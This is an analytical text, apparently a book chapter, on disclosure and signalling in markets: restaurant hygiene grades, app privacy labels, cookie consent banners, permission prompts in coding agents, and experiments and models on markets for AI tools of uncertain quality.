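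The outbreak is the better explanation, but grading may still have affected health. The corrected comparison with Southern California gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.10, which is compatible with anything from an 18% fall in admissions to a 22% rise. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that the improved methods lacked the statistical power to detect even substantial effects.

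The re-examination did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding looks fairly secure, and a later experiment with online labels is consistent with it. According to *Digitizing Disclosure*, posting San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert.

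Scores in Los Angeles also rose, but it is harder to tell how much cleaner the kitchens became. Without the hospital data, the evidence comes mainly from the inspectors' own records, and the spike at 90 suggests that some inspectors were adjusting scores.

### When nearly every restaurant gets an A

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947, using the same cut-offs as Los Angeles. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) looked up the latest grades of 8,941 restaurants there and found eight Bs, no Cs and As for all the rest. Among all the establishments that inspectors scored, 703 had a score of exactly 90 and two had 89. NBC 7 San Diego found much the same in nearly 35,000 routine inspections, of which 100 resulted in a B and 11 in a C.

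The drop at 89 is too sudden to be easily explained by restaurants cleaning up just enough to reach 90, though some may have done so. Inspectors have some discretion over what to cite and how many points to deduct. One told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1980 that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but described usually giving a warning instead. Restaurants could also pay for another inspection. Of the 62 graded restaurants that had scored below 90, half were back above 90 within about a week.

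The numerical scores were still informative. A San Diego restaurant that scored 95 or more had an 80% chance of doing so again at its next routine inspection, compared with 47% for one that scored lower. Diners who saw the scores could therefore have chosen restaurants that were likely to be cleaner. But the letter grades put almost all of these restaurants in the same category, which is close to a pooling equilibrium, even though a public official had inspected every kitchen.

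Much of the pressure on inspectors comes from the cut-off. Makofske (2017) argues in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* that broad letter grades give restaurants near a cut-off a relatively weak incentive to improve hygiene and a strong one to get inspectors to raise a score that falls just short. A kitchen that scores 89 is hardly dirtier than one that scores 90, but at Los Angeles prices the difference could be worth about $13,000 a year. Printing the score on the card would make that one point matter less and give customers information that the letter leaves out, though they might find the number harder to interpret.

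Governments can also inflate grades by changing the rules. Louisville, Kentucky, required a score of 93 for an A until 2010, then lowered the requirement to 90 in January 2011 and to 85 that September.

New York City had the opposite problem. It introduced letter grades in July 2010, and about 61% of the restaurants it inspected each month received an A, so customers could see differences between restaurants. But Ho found that the score behind a restaurant's grade explained less than 2% of the variation in its next score, compared with about a quarter in San Diego. He suspected that New York's more complicated scoring rules made inspectors less consistent.

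New York's inspectors also seem to have responded to the cut-off. The city counts violation points, and a restaurant needs 13 or fewer to earn an A. Before grading began, 1,424 inspections ended with 13 points and 1,784 with 14. Afterwards, 3,923 ended with 13 and 1,416 with 14.

Even a consistent score may not measure what diners care about most. Food Safety News (2023) describes a study of Tennessee inspections from 1993 to 2000, which found that scores alone did not predict which restaurants would have a food poisoning outbreak. Outbreaks were rare in the data, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Individual inspectors' average scores in Tennessee also varied widely, from 69 to 92, according to figures Ho cites.

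### Privacy labels that developers write

Apple's label lists the kinds of data an app collects under three headings: data used to track the user across other companies' apps and websites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. An app that collects no data is labelled "Data Not Collected". Since 8 December 2020, developers have had to answer Apple's questions whenever they submit a new app or an update. In 2022, Google introduced a similar "data safety" section for Android apps, which developers also fill in themselves.

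Unlike restaurant hygiene grades, app privacy labels go up without a prior inspection. Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* reported in January 2021 that Apple acknowledged in small print on its labels that it had not verified the information. He checked about two dozen apps and found many of the labels false or misleading. One was for the game Satisfying Slime Simulator, which claimed to collect no data but sent Facebook, Google and other companies information that could identify his phone.

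Larger studies have compared labels with the data apps send. Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, put recognisable made-up data on test iPhones, opened 1,687 apps from the German App Store and recorded their internet traffic. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data their labels did not declare. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers did not create accounts or use the apps after opening them.

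Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, tested apps from the British App Store, 22% of which claimed to collect no data. About 69% of these contacted a known tracking company's server the first time they were opened, compared with about 92% of the other apps. Apps that made the claim were therefore over three times as likely to contact no tracker at launch (31% against 8%), but the claim was not a reliable sign that an app avoided trackers. Some labels on apps that contacted trackers may still have been accurate under Apple's rules, which do not count data as "collected" if the recipient keeps it only long enough to answer a request.

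A privacy label can also list the right data but give the wrong reason for collecting it. A developer might, for example, declare that an app collects a device identifier to make its features work, when the app also sends the identifier to an advertising company. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that detects this. The tool examines an app's code, runs the app and uses the traffic to infer what data leaves the phone and why. The researchers tested 5,102 iPhone apps and found that inaccurate labels were widespread. Some labels omitted data altogether, while others listed the data with a false or incomplete purpose.

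The evidence on Google's labels is less direct. In *See No Evil*, Mozilla (2023) compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with the apps' privacy policies. It rated 16 of them "poor" and another 15 as needing improvement. TikTok's label stated that the app shared no data with third parties, while its privacy policy described sharing data with advertisers. Google objected that a privacy policy may cover many of a company's products, whereas a label covers one app. The criticism is fair, since a mismatch between two documents doesn't show which one is wrong. However, Google's definition of "sharing" leaves out some transfers, such as those to companies that process data for the developer, so a label can mislead users even if it follows Google's rules.

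"Data Not Collected" has also become common. *Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Labels in the Apple App Store* (Balash, Ali and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 1.6 million apps for over a year. By the end, 70% had labels, and 42% of those claimed to collect no data. The researchers suspected that many developers had chosen this answer just to meet Apple's requirement, but they did not test the apps. Developers who had added a label rarely changed it afterwards.

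### Honest mistakes and deliberate lies

Recording an app's traffic can show that its label is wrong, but not whether the developer meant to deceive anyone. For *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 iPhone developers fill in labels for their own apps and interviewed them about it. Their mistakes included misunderstanding Apple's definitions of terms such as "collect" and "track", and overlooking data gathered by other companies' code. Most apps contain such code, for example to show advertisements or report crashes, and the developer may not know everything it sends.

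Some developers declared more data than their apps collected, which someone trying to look trustworthy would have no reason to do. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues (2024) found signs of both overstatement and understatement in *Unpacking Privacy Labels*, a study of 1.1 million Android apps, and heard from developers who struggled with Google's form too. So confusion accounts for a good part of the inaccuracy. But twelve volunteers who let researchers watch them work are unlikely to include many liars, so the interviews can't show how common deliberate lies are.

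The two kinds of error have the same effect on users, but the difference matters for enforcement. If honest developers often get their labels wrong, a heavy fine for every false label would fall on many of them. Under its stated policy, which is milder, Apple audits some labels, asks developers to correct mistakes, and may reject updates or remove an app if they don't. A dishonest developer can therefore claim to have made a mistake, correct the label and keep whatever it gained in the meantime. In the earlier calculation, this makes F close to zero for a first offence, so even frequent audits would do little to deter lying.

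Making the form easier to complete correctly would help. Since 2024 Apple has required the makers of many widely used software components to supply a file listing the data their code collects, and its development tools can combine these files into a report for the app's developer. A developer with that report has less excuse for leaving something off the form, and Apple has a better case for punishing those who do. But the component makers write the files themselves, so someone still has to check them against what the code sends.

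## Privacy policies, cookie banners and permission prompts

Apple's privacy labels describe what an app collects and leave people to decide whether to install it. Consent rules go further by requiring a company to get the user's agreement before it collects the data. The most familiar result is the cookie banner. Cookies are small files that let a website, or an advertising company working with it, recognise a returning browser. EU law requires a site to get consent before it stores any cookies it doesn't strictly need. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, this consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous.

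In principle, consent could separate good companies from bad ones. If people agreed to modest requests and refused invasive ones, a company would have to treat data well to get much of it. For this to work, people would need to know what they were agreeing to and be able to refuse about as easily as accept.

### The cost of checking a website

*Why We Can't Be Bothered to Read Privacy Policies* (Vila, Greenstadt and Molnar, 2003) adapts Akerlof's used-car model to websites. A visitor cannot immediately tell whether a site respects privacy but can find out with some effort, for example by reading its policy. The site can respect privacy or sell the visitor's data. The table shows the visitor's payoff first and the site's second.

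| | Site respects privacy | Site sells the data |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor checks | B − T, P − S | −T, 0 |
| Visitor doesn't check | B, P − S | B − V, P + I |

B is the visitor's benefit from the transaction, T is the cost of checking, and V is the harm from a privacy violation. P is the site's profit, S is the cost of guaranteeing privacy, and I is the income from selling data. If a visitor checks and finds that the site is bad, the visitor leaves and the site earns nothing.

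If every site respects privacy, visitors gain nothing by checking, so they stop. Sites can then earn more by selling data, which gives visitors a reason to check again, and the cycle repeats. Vila and colleagues saw some evidence of this in the late 1990s, when abuses made people pay attention and privacy policies multiplied.

The payoffs also imply a balance point where neither side gains by changing its behaviour. There, the share of sites that respect privacy is 1 − T/(V − B), and the share of visitors who check is (S + I)/(P + I). Suppose a transaction is worth $10 to the visitor and a violation costs $30. If checking costs $2, 90% of sites respect privacy. If it costs $6, only 70% do. The share of visitors who check stays the same, because T does not appear in the second formula. Once checking costs more than about $6.70, visitors would do better to avoid the sites altogether, an option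 that the table leaves out, and the market collapses as it does in Akerlof's model.

Websites can lower T by adopting a uniform format or raise it by writing obscure policies. Visitors have to decide whether to open a policy before they know how hard it is to read, so they go by what policies are usually like. A good site that writes a short, clear policy may therefore gain very little from it.

The model generously assumes that checking reveals the truth, but a privacy policy contains only what the site chooses to write about itself. Cecere, Le Guel and Omrani (2018), in *Why Does No One Read Website Privacy Policies*, argue that when a site knows hardly anyone reads its policy, including the authorities, it has no incentive to declare what it does with the data. Cooper, in *Does Privacy Want to Unravel*, adds that the FTC lacks a remedy strong enough to deter deception. Without such a remedy,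 readers have little reason to believe a good policy, so good sites can't use theirs to start the unravelling that would expose the others.

### How little people read

McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), estimated how much time Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited. The policies of 75 popular websites had a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read. By their estimate, the average internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online.

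They valued this time at $781 billion a year across the United States, compared with about $21 billion for all online advertising in the country in 2007. The exact figure is uncertain because they had no annual count of the sites people visited and extrapolated from weekly and monthly data. Nearly four-fifths of the total also comes from time at work, which they valued at twice the average wage. But the time spent reading at home would be worth $164 billion by itself, so their main point would hold even if the total were much too high.

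People spend far less time than this on policies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a social network invented for the study. About 74% skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a document that should have taken about half an hour to read. Everyone saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on them, though they should have taken at least 15 minutes to read.

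The terms said that NameDrop would share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms. Since 7% declined but only about 2% had noticed the clauses, most of those who declined must have had another reason. In this experiment, a company with outrageous terms would have attracted almost as many users as one with reasonable terms, though people might take more care with a real service that held their bank details.

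### Experiments with consent screens

People may answer even a short consent screen without thinking. Consent fatigue means that people pay less attention to consent requests as they see more of them, until they agree by habit. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, found signs of such a habit before cookie banners became common. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool a consent request in one of twelve versions. Fewer people consented when the request was polite or the buttons made clear that the decision was voluntary. People agreed more readily the more the screen resembled a software licence agreement, which users have to accept before installing a program. Because these users had sought out a privacy tool, one would expect them to be more careful than most.

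Defaults have an even larger effect. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, tested cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. One experiment compared nine notices. Two of them listed the same categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, but the boxes started empty in one and already ticked in the other. About a third of visitors responded to each notice. The table shows how many of them accepted every category, next to figures from Cookiebot, which supplies consent notices to other websites.

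| | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping site | 0.16% | 83.55% |
| About 2,000 Cookiebot sites | 5.59% | 98.84% |

Neither column is a good measure of what people want, because most visitors submitted whatever the site had preselected. When Utz and colleagues offered plain "Accept" and "Decline" buttons instead, more people accepted than declined.

A notice's position also has an effect, mainly on whether people respond at all. About 37% of visitors interacted with a notice in the bottom left corner of the screen, compared with 3% for a bar across the top. In a small follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on a notice said they did so because it annoyed them, and 13 out of habit. Of the 94 people who described what "Decline" would do, 28 expected to lose access to the site and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted.

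A site can also make refusal harder by moving it to a second page. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on the next page. In 93% of cases, participants never went beyond the first page. Listing the purposes or the companies involved on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. When participants later saw a summary of their answers, 11 disagreed that it matched their ideal settings. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated.

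A larger experiment found a weaker effect. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, gave a similar extension to 563 Americans, who first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. The extension tried to apply each choice on the real site, so people's choices had consequences. Hiding the reject button cut rejections by 18 points on the assigned sites and 9 points in ordinary browsing. Acceptance rose by only 8 and 5 points, partly because some people closed the banner without choosing. Changing the colours or the order of the buttons made little difference.

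When all the options were visible, participants accepted every cookie in 61% of their choices during ordinary browsing. A high consent rate therefore does not prove manipulation. The reason participants most often gave for accepting was that they trusted the site.

Farronato and colleagues also tested for fatigue by showing banners at most once every 10 minutes to half the participants and at most once an hour to the rest. They found no significant difference in what people chose, but people closed more banners without answering as the week went on. A week is too short to test a habit that may take years to form. The experiments give better evidence that people answer with little thought than that each extra banner makes them more careless.

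### Why manipulation pays

An honest site shows all the options and treats a closed banner as a refusal. A manipulative site hides the reject button and, as is usual in the United States, treats a closed banner as acceptance. In the ordinary browsing that Farronato and colleagues observed, 61% of visitors to the honest site would accept all cookies. On the manipulative site, about 66% would accept and another 24% would close the banner, so the site could track roughly 90%. More than half of the participants believed that closing a banner rejected cookies.

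The manipulative site gets data from about 50% more people without treating that data any better. In the earlier calculation, the benefit V is therefore larger for the untrustworthy site, and redesigning a banner costs almost nothing. This is worse than pooling, because if websites published their consent rates as evidence of public trust, a high rate could be a sign of an untrustworthy site. In 2018 Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers of consent screens, reported that over 90% of users had consented. That figure may reflect how Quantcast's customers set up their screens as much as what users thought of those customers.

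Consent also depends more on the visitor than on the site. In the same experiment, differences between people were more than five times as large as differences between websites. People were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept cookies on sites they regularly visited than on sites they had never heard of. Familiarity may be a reasonable guide to how a site behaves, but it mostly helps well-known companies and does nothing for a new site with excellent practices.

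The manipulation is easy to detect because consent screens are public. Nouwens and colleagues wrote a program to check whether the consent screens on 680 popular British websites required a clear action to consent, let users reject everything in no more clicks than accepting everything, and left optional boxes unticked. Only 11.8% of the sites passed all three tests, which the researchers considered the minimum that European law required. Half had no "reject all" button. A regulator could run such a program continuously and act against the few companies that supply the screens. The low compliance rate more than a year after the GDPR took effect suggests that site owners weren't much afraid of a penalty.

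It is harder to tell whether a site respects a visitor's answer. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study by Matte, Bielova and Santos, who found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had made any choice. The researchers could detect this because the signal passes through the visitor's browser, but outsiders cannot see what a company does with the data on its own servers.

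### When a simpler notice helps

Privacy information can affect what people do if it is simple and appears at the right moment. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), participants used a shopping search engine to buy batteries and a sex toy with their own credit cards. Those who saw a privacy rating beside each seller's price were more likely to choose sellers with better privacy, and paid about 60 cents more on purchases of around $15.

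Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) got a much less encouraging result in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*. They showed people a privacy notice, then asked them for intimate personal information. Some saw a notice rewritten according to recommended practice, and others saw a short warning label. Simplification had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, what they were willing to disclose, or what rights they expected to have.

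The most likely explanation is that the shoppers could compare several sellers of the same product, so a better rating gave them a reason to choose one over another, as a hygiene grade does for diners choosing between restaurants. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's participants saw a single notice before a task they had already decided to do. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the kind of information at stake, so they don't establish that comparison made the difference. But a cookie banner is more like Ben-Shahar and Chilton's notice, since it appears after someone has already chosen the site.

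The shopping result also has a weakness as a model for regulation. The search engine calculated its ratings from sellers' own machine-readable privacy policies, so a seller that lied in its policy would have received a good rating and, on this evidence, could have charged more. Better presentation increases V for everyone who makes the claim, whether or not it is true, so checking becomes more important.

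### Training on users' chats

AI developers ask for similar consent to train models on people's conversations. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, changed its consumer terms so that it could train on users' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which was on by default. If users left it on, Anthropic could keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not cover business customers. OpenAI already trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations by default and offered a setting to turn this off.

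The switch is on by default, like a pre-ticked box. If chatbot users behave at all like the visitors to the German shopping site, most of them will keep the default, and the number who leave the switch on will be weak evidence of how many want to contribute their chats. Chats can also be far more revealing than browsing records, and it is hard to predict what a model might learn from them. Even someone who reads the pop-up carefully has little basis for comparing one developer with another.

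A developer could set the switch to off and ask people to turn it on, though it would probably collect much less data. That default would distinguish trustworthy developers only if untrustworthy ones lost more by choosing it, just as education signals ability in Spence's model because it is harder for less able workers. A developer with plenty of other data would give up little, whether or not it was trustworthy. Users would also have to notice the default before it could affect their choice of chatbot.

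Compliance with a training opt-out is harder to check than compliance with a cookie refusal. Researchers can catch a website that ignores a refusal by watching a browser's traffic, but they can't inspect a developer's training data that way. A model might occasionally repeat a private conversation, but that is a very unreliable way to detect violations. Someone with access to the developer's systems would have to check that chats from users who opted out never entered the training data.

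### Approval prompts in coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask for permission before doing something potentially harmful, such as deleting files or sending data over the internet. This lets a person make each decision, but an agent can produce dozens of prompts in an afternoon. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts.

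A 93% approval rate does not show whether users are paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the user approves 930. A careful user could have refused all 10 harmful requests and 60 unhelpful ones. A user who approved requests at random at the same rate would also have refused about 70, but would have approved about nine of the harmful ones. To distinguish the two, a developer would have to insert harmless imitations of dangerous requests into ordinary work and publish how often users approved them.

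Approval prompts are therefore poor evidence that a developer is trustworthy. A careful developer and a careless one can both advertise that a human approves every risky action, and their prompts may look identical. The careless developer's agent might make many more dangerous requests, but users who approve out of habit would not notice until something went wrong. The developer can also use the prompt as an excuse, since the user agreed to the action.

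Developers can instead ask users for permission less often. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer with limited internet access, reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks only before going outside it. People may then take the remaining prompts more seriously. They also depend more on the limits the developer sets, but outside experts can test those limits by trying to break out of the sandbox, which is easier than checking how carefully users read prompts.

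### Moving cookie choices into the browser

The European Commission took a similar approach to cookies in November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of proposed changes to EU digital law. People would be able to refuse cookies with a single click, and a site would then have to wait at least six months before asking again for the same purpose. Websites would also have to respect choices that people set once in their browsers, although media companies would be exempt. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had to agree on a text before the changes could become law.

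A single cookie setting in the browser would save people a lot of time. Farronato and colleagues found that participants spent about seven seconds on each banner in ordinary browsing. They estimated that making one choice for all websites would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than the best banner with clearly explained defaults, mostly because of the time saved. They also estimated that a browser that rejected all cookies for everyone would leave the average user better off than the best banner would, although most participants preferred to accept cookies.

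These estimates assume that people make their choice in the browser without being manipulated and that websites comply with it. An earlier browser signal, Do Not Track, relied on voluntary compliance and is now defunct. Privacy laws in 12 American states support its successor, Global Privacy Control. Whoever designs the browser's settings screen would also gain the influence over defaults that individual websites have now. This is a practical concern because Google, which makes the most widely used browser, earns most of its money from advertising.

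A browser setting would end consent fatigue if sites had to accept a refusal as final, because people would no longer face repeated decisions. But if a site could respond by asking for an exception or offering a paid version without tracking, people would soon be dismissing those requests instead. Under the Commission's proposal, news sites could go on showing banners to everyone.

A single setting would also treat careful and careless websites alike, whether the user accepted or rejected all tracking. This would lose very little information at present, since consent depends so weakly on how sites behave. But a browser could instead accept requests only from sites that met conditions the user had chosen, such as deleting data within a month. An early standard called P3P took a similar approach, with sites publishing their policies in a form that browsers could read. It never caught on, partly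 because website owners found it too complicated and no regulator made browsers use it. A new version would need legal backing and someone to check that the sites really deleted the data.

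## A simulated market for AI tools of hidden quality

Researchers who study real labels and consent screens can rarely tell how much people's choices would have improved with better information. In a simulated market, the experimenters decide which products are bad, so they can compare every choice with the best one available. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built such a market for AI tools in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, modelling it on Akerlof's market for used cars.

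### Ten AI systems, some of them bad

The researchers recruited 330 participants online. Each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth 10 pence.

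The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The pool changed after every round, so participants couldn't find a good system and stick with it. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants knew that this number stayed the same, but not what it was.

Each system had two quality scores. The first was its accuracy on a test, about 65% or 90%. The second was the quality of its training data, low or high, which represented how well the system would handle cases unlike those in the test. Good systems scored high on both. Bad systems always had low data quality, but a third of them still had high accuracy, like products that do well on a benchmark but badly in use. The accuracy score alone could therefore identify some bad systems but could not confirm that a system was good.

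For each number of bad systems, 50 people saw no scores and another 50 saw only accuracy. A further 30 people saw both scores in a market with nine bad systems.

### What a perfectly rational participant would do

Erlei and colleagues compared people's choices with those of someone who cares only about expected earnings and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If a share b of the systems is bad, the chance that a system with a high accuracy score is good is

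(1 − b) / ((1 − b) + b/3)

With six bad systems this is 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds, since four good systems and two bad ones have the high score. The table shows how often a delegated answer would be right if the participant picked a system at random, either from all ten or from those with high accuracy scores.

| Bad systems | No scores shown | Accuracy shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
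| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so an average participant should always delegate when three systems are bad. When six are bad, the participant should delegate only if accuracy is visible. When nine are bad, the participant should delegate only if both scores are visible, because they can then identify the one good system.

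### How people used the accuracy score

Participants delegated less to AI when more systems were bad, but they adjusted much too little. Across the groups that saw no scores or only accuracy, they delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were, and 33% when nine were. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and thirty rounds of feedback hardly helped. When asked how many systems were bad, they guessed too high in the market with three bad systems and too low in the other two, and their guesses did not improve significantly.

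Showing accuracy had no significant effect on how often people delegated, even with six bad systems, where it should have moved an average participant from never delegating to always delegating. It did change which systems they picked. The next table compares the share of delegated decisions that went to bad systems, as Erlei and colleagues measured it, with the share that random picks among the high scorers would produce.

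| Bad systems | No scores shown | Accuracy shown | Random pick among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

These better picks explain almost all of the increase in earnings. With three bad systems, about 27% of delegated decisions moved from a system that was right 15% of the time to one that was right 90% of the time, which made delegated answers 20 percentage points more accurate. Since people delegated 60% of their decisions, this added 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions, worth 36 coins, compared with a measured gain of 36.4. The measured gain fell to 23.8 coins with six bad systems and to a statistically insignificant 8 with nine.

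Making accuracy visible offset roughly two-thirds of the loss from doubling the number of bad systems. Without scores, participants earned 39 fewer coins per ten decisions when they faced six bad systems instead of three. With accuracy visible, those facing six bad systems still earned 14 fewer coins than those facing three without scores. Erlei and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they describe it as strong enough to offset the doubling.

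The researchers also conclude that people used the score less well as bad systems became more common. They report that the share of delegations going to bad systems was 15 percentage points "too high" with six bad systems out of ten, and 55 points with nine. These figures seem to use benchmarks of 20% and 30%, the share of all ten systems that are bad but have a high score. But someone choosing only among high scorers faces two bad systems out of six in the first case and three out of four in the second. Against those benchmarks, participants were only about 1 and 10 points too high. The score became less useful mainly because most high-scoring systems were bad, and participants could not have fixed that by reading the score more carefully.

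The remaining 10 points may have arisen because more careful participants stopped using AI when nine systems were bad, leaving less careful ones to make most of the choices. Participants also had to move the cursor over a system to see its score, so someone who checked only one or two might have settled for a 65%, which looks better than a person's own 55%. The 5.5% in the first row is lower than the scores alone should have allowed, by too much to be luck, so participants may have had some other clue.

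### When people could identify the good system

The 30 people who saw both scores could identify the one good system with certainty, but they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. A few of the delegated decisions went to bad systems, so the good one handled about 53% of all decisions. Delegating everything to it would have earned each participant 147 more coins on average, equivalent to about five more correct answers out of 30.

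Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but the experiment did not test these explanations. The stakes were also low, since those 147 coins were worth about 49 pence, and some participants may have preferred to judge hotel reviews themselves.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people generally use AI too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people in question-answering teams failed to adopt correct AI advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. But Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that people paid too much for algorithms' stock forecasts, which were no better than those from other sources. Participants kept overpaying after detailed feedback on what the advice had been worth.

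Despite this reluctance, seeing both scores raised earnings by 91 coins per ten decisions in the market with nine bad systems, while seeing accuracy alone raised them by 8. This fits poorly with the researchers' advice that regulators should prefer simple disclosures to exhaustive ones. "Full" disclosure in this experiment meant two scores on a screen, so the results give no reason to think that a long technical report would help, but they do show that adding the right second score can make a large difference.

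### What the experiment leaves out

Every score in the experiment was a true test result, and disclosing it was free. The sellers were part of the software and could not lie, change their prices, improve their systems or leave the market. The experiment therefore tests whether buyers can use an honest signal, but it does not test whether sellers would send one.

A small amount of lying would have removed the benefit. When six systems are bad, four of those six have low accuracy scores. If the sellers of two of those four claimed 90% accuracy, the high scorers would be four good systems and four bad ones. A random pick among them would be right 52.5% of the time, slightly worse than an average person working alone.

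Quality was also unusually simple, because it meant the chance of a right answer, and participants learned after each round whether they had got one. A developer's safety testing concerns failures that may be rare, delayed or invisible to the user, and Erlei and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond quite differently to information about safety or fairness. The gap between good and bad systems was also very large. A real product that got 85% of yes-or-no questions wrong would not last long. Avoiding bad systems would be worth less if the gap were smaller.

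Finally, only people who answered every question about the instructions correctly could take part. Most buyers of AI tools have not been tested on what an accuracy score means, so the results may overstate how well the public would use one.

### When too few buyers understand a certificate

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) presents a purely theoretical model in which sellers do respond and only some buyers understand the information. A credence good is a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it, such as a car repair. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) provides some evidence that AI advice can be like this. Its online experiment with 1,263 people found that participants could not verify the quality of the algorithm advising them.

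The model has two companies, each of which chooses whether to offer a basic AI model or a more reliable one. The choice depends on six quantities:

- v is what the extra reliability is worth to each user.
- d is what each user loses because the reliable model is slower.
- m is the extra cost of serving each user with it.
- K is the fixed cost of developing it, per user in the whole market.
- s is the share of users who understand a certificate of reliability.
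- t measures how attached users are to one company for unrelated reasons, such as a familiar interface.

Certificates are always truthful. Users who understand them will pay for reliability, while the rest notice only the price and the delay. On average, then, users see the reliable model as worth sv − d more than the basic one, although it is worth v − d more.

If both companies offer the basic model, each earns t/2 per user in the market. If one switches to the reliable model and both then adjust their prices, the one that switched earns

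(3t + sv − d − m)² / 18t − K

Even if development were free, switching would be profitable only if sv were greater than d + m, so s must exceed (d + m)/v. The share must be higher still to cover K. In the full model, the company can also spend money on certification to raise s. The calculation below leaves out this spending and takes s as given.

Zhang and colleagues give no numerical threshold, but their formula yields one for any set of figures. Suppose reliability is worth $20 to each user, the delay costs each user $2, serving each user costs an extra $4, development costs $1.10 per user, and t is $5. If both companies sell basic models, each earns $2.50 per user in the market. The reliable model breaks even on running costs when 30% of users understand the certificate, and covers its development cost when 45% do.

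Below 45%, the only stable outcome is for both companies to offer the basic model. Neither gains by switching to the reliable model alone, and if both offered the reliable model, either could earn more by switching back. Just above 45%, one company offers the reliable model and the other offers the basic one. Above about 49%, both offer the reliable model.

Now suppose 40% of users understand the certificate. A company that switched would earn an extra 71 cents per user before paying the $1.10 development cost, so neither company switches. But if one did, society would gain about $6.80 per user after all costs. The social gain is larger because users who can't read the certificate would also benefit from fewer errors, though they wouldn't have been willing to pay for them. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. It is a form of pooling in which the better product never gets built,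 whereas Akerlof's good cars exist but their owners don't sell them.

A regulator could try to raise s by making certificates easier to understand. It could also make companies liable for harm from errors, which would make the basic model more expensive to offer and would work even if no users understood the certificates. If liability narrowed the gap in running costs from $4 to $2, the threshold would fall from 45% to 35%.

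*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers* (Fishman and Hagerty, 2003) showed that sellers may choose not to disclose information if too few customers can understand it. Mandating disclosure then helps informed customers, hurts the seller and doesn't affect uninformed customers. In Zhang and colleagues' model, uninformed users can benefit too, because informed users make it profitable to build a better product.

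The 45% threshold also depends on every certificate being true. If users who understood certificates knew that one in five was false, and so valued reliability at $16 instead of $20, the threshold would rise to about 56%.

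## Labels that say AI was used

A true label saying that AI made a picture or wrote a text often hurts the person who adds it, because many people trust AI-made work less. In this it differs from a true certificate of quality, which usually helps the seller who holds it. EU law has required AI labels for some content since August 2026, so people who obey it may lose readers and customers to people who don't.

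### What Article 50 requires

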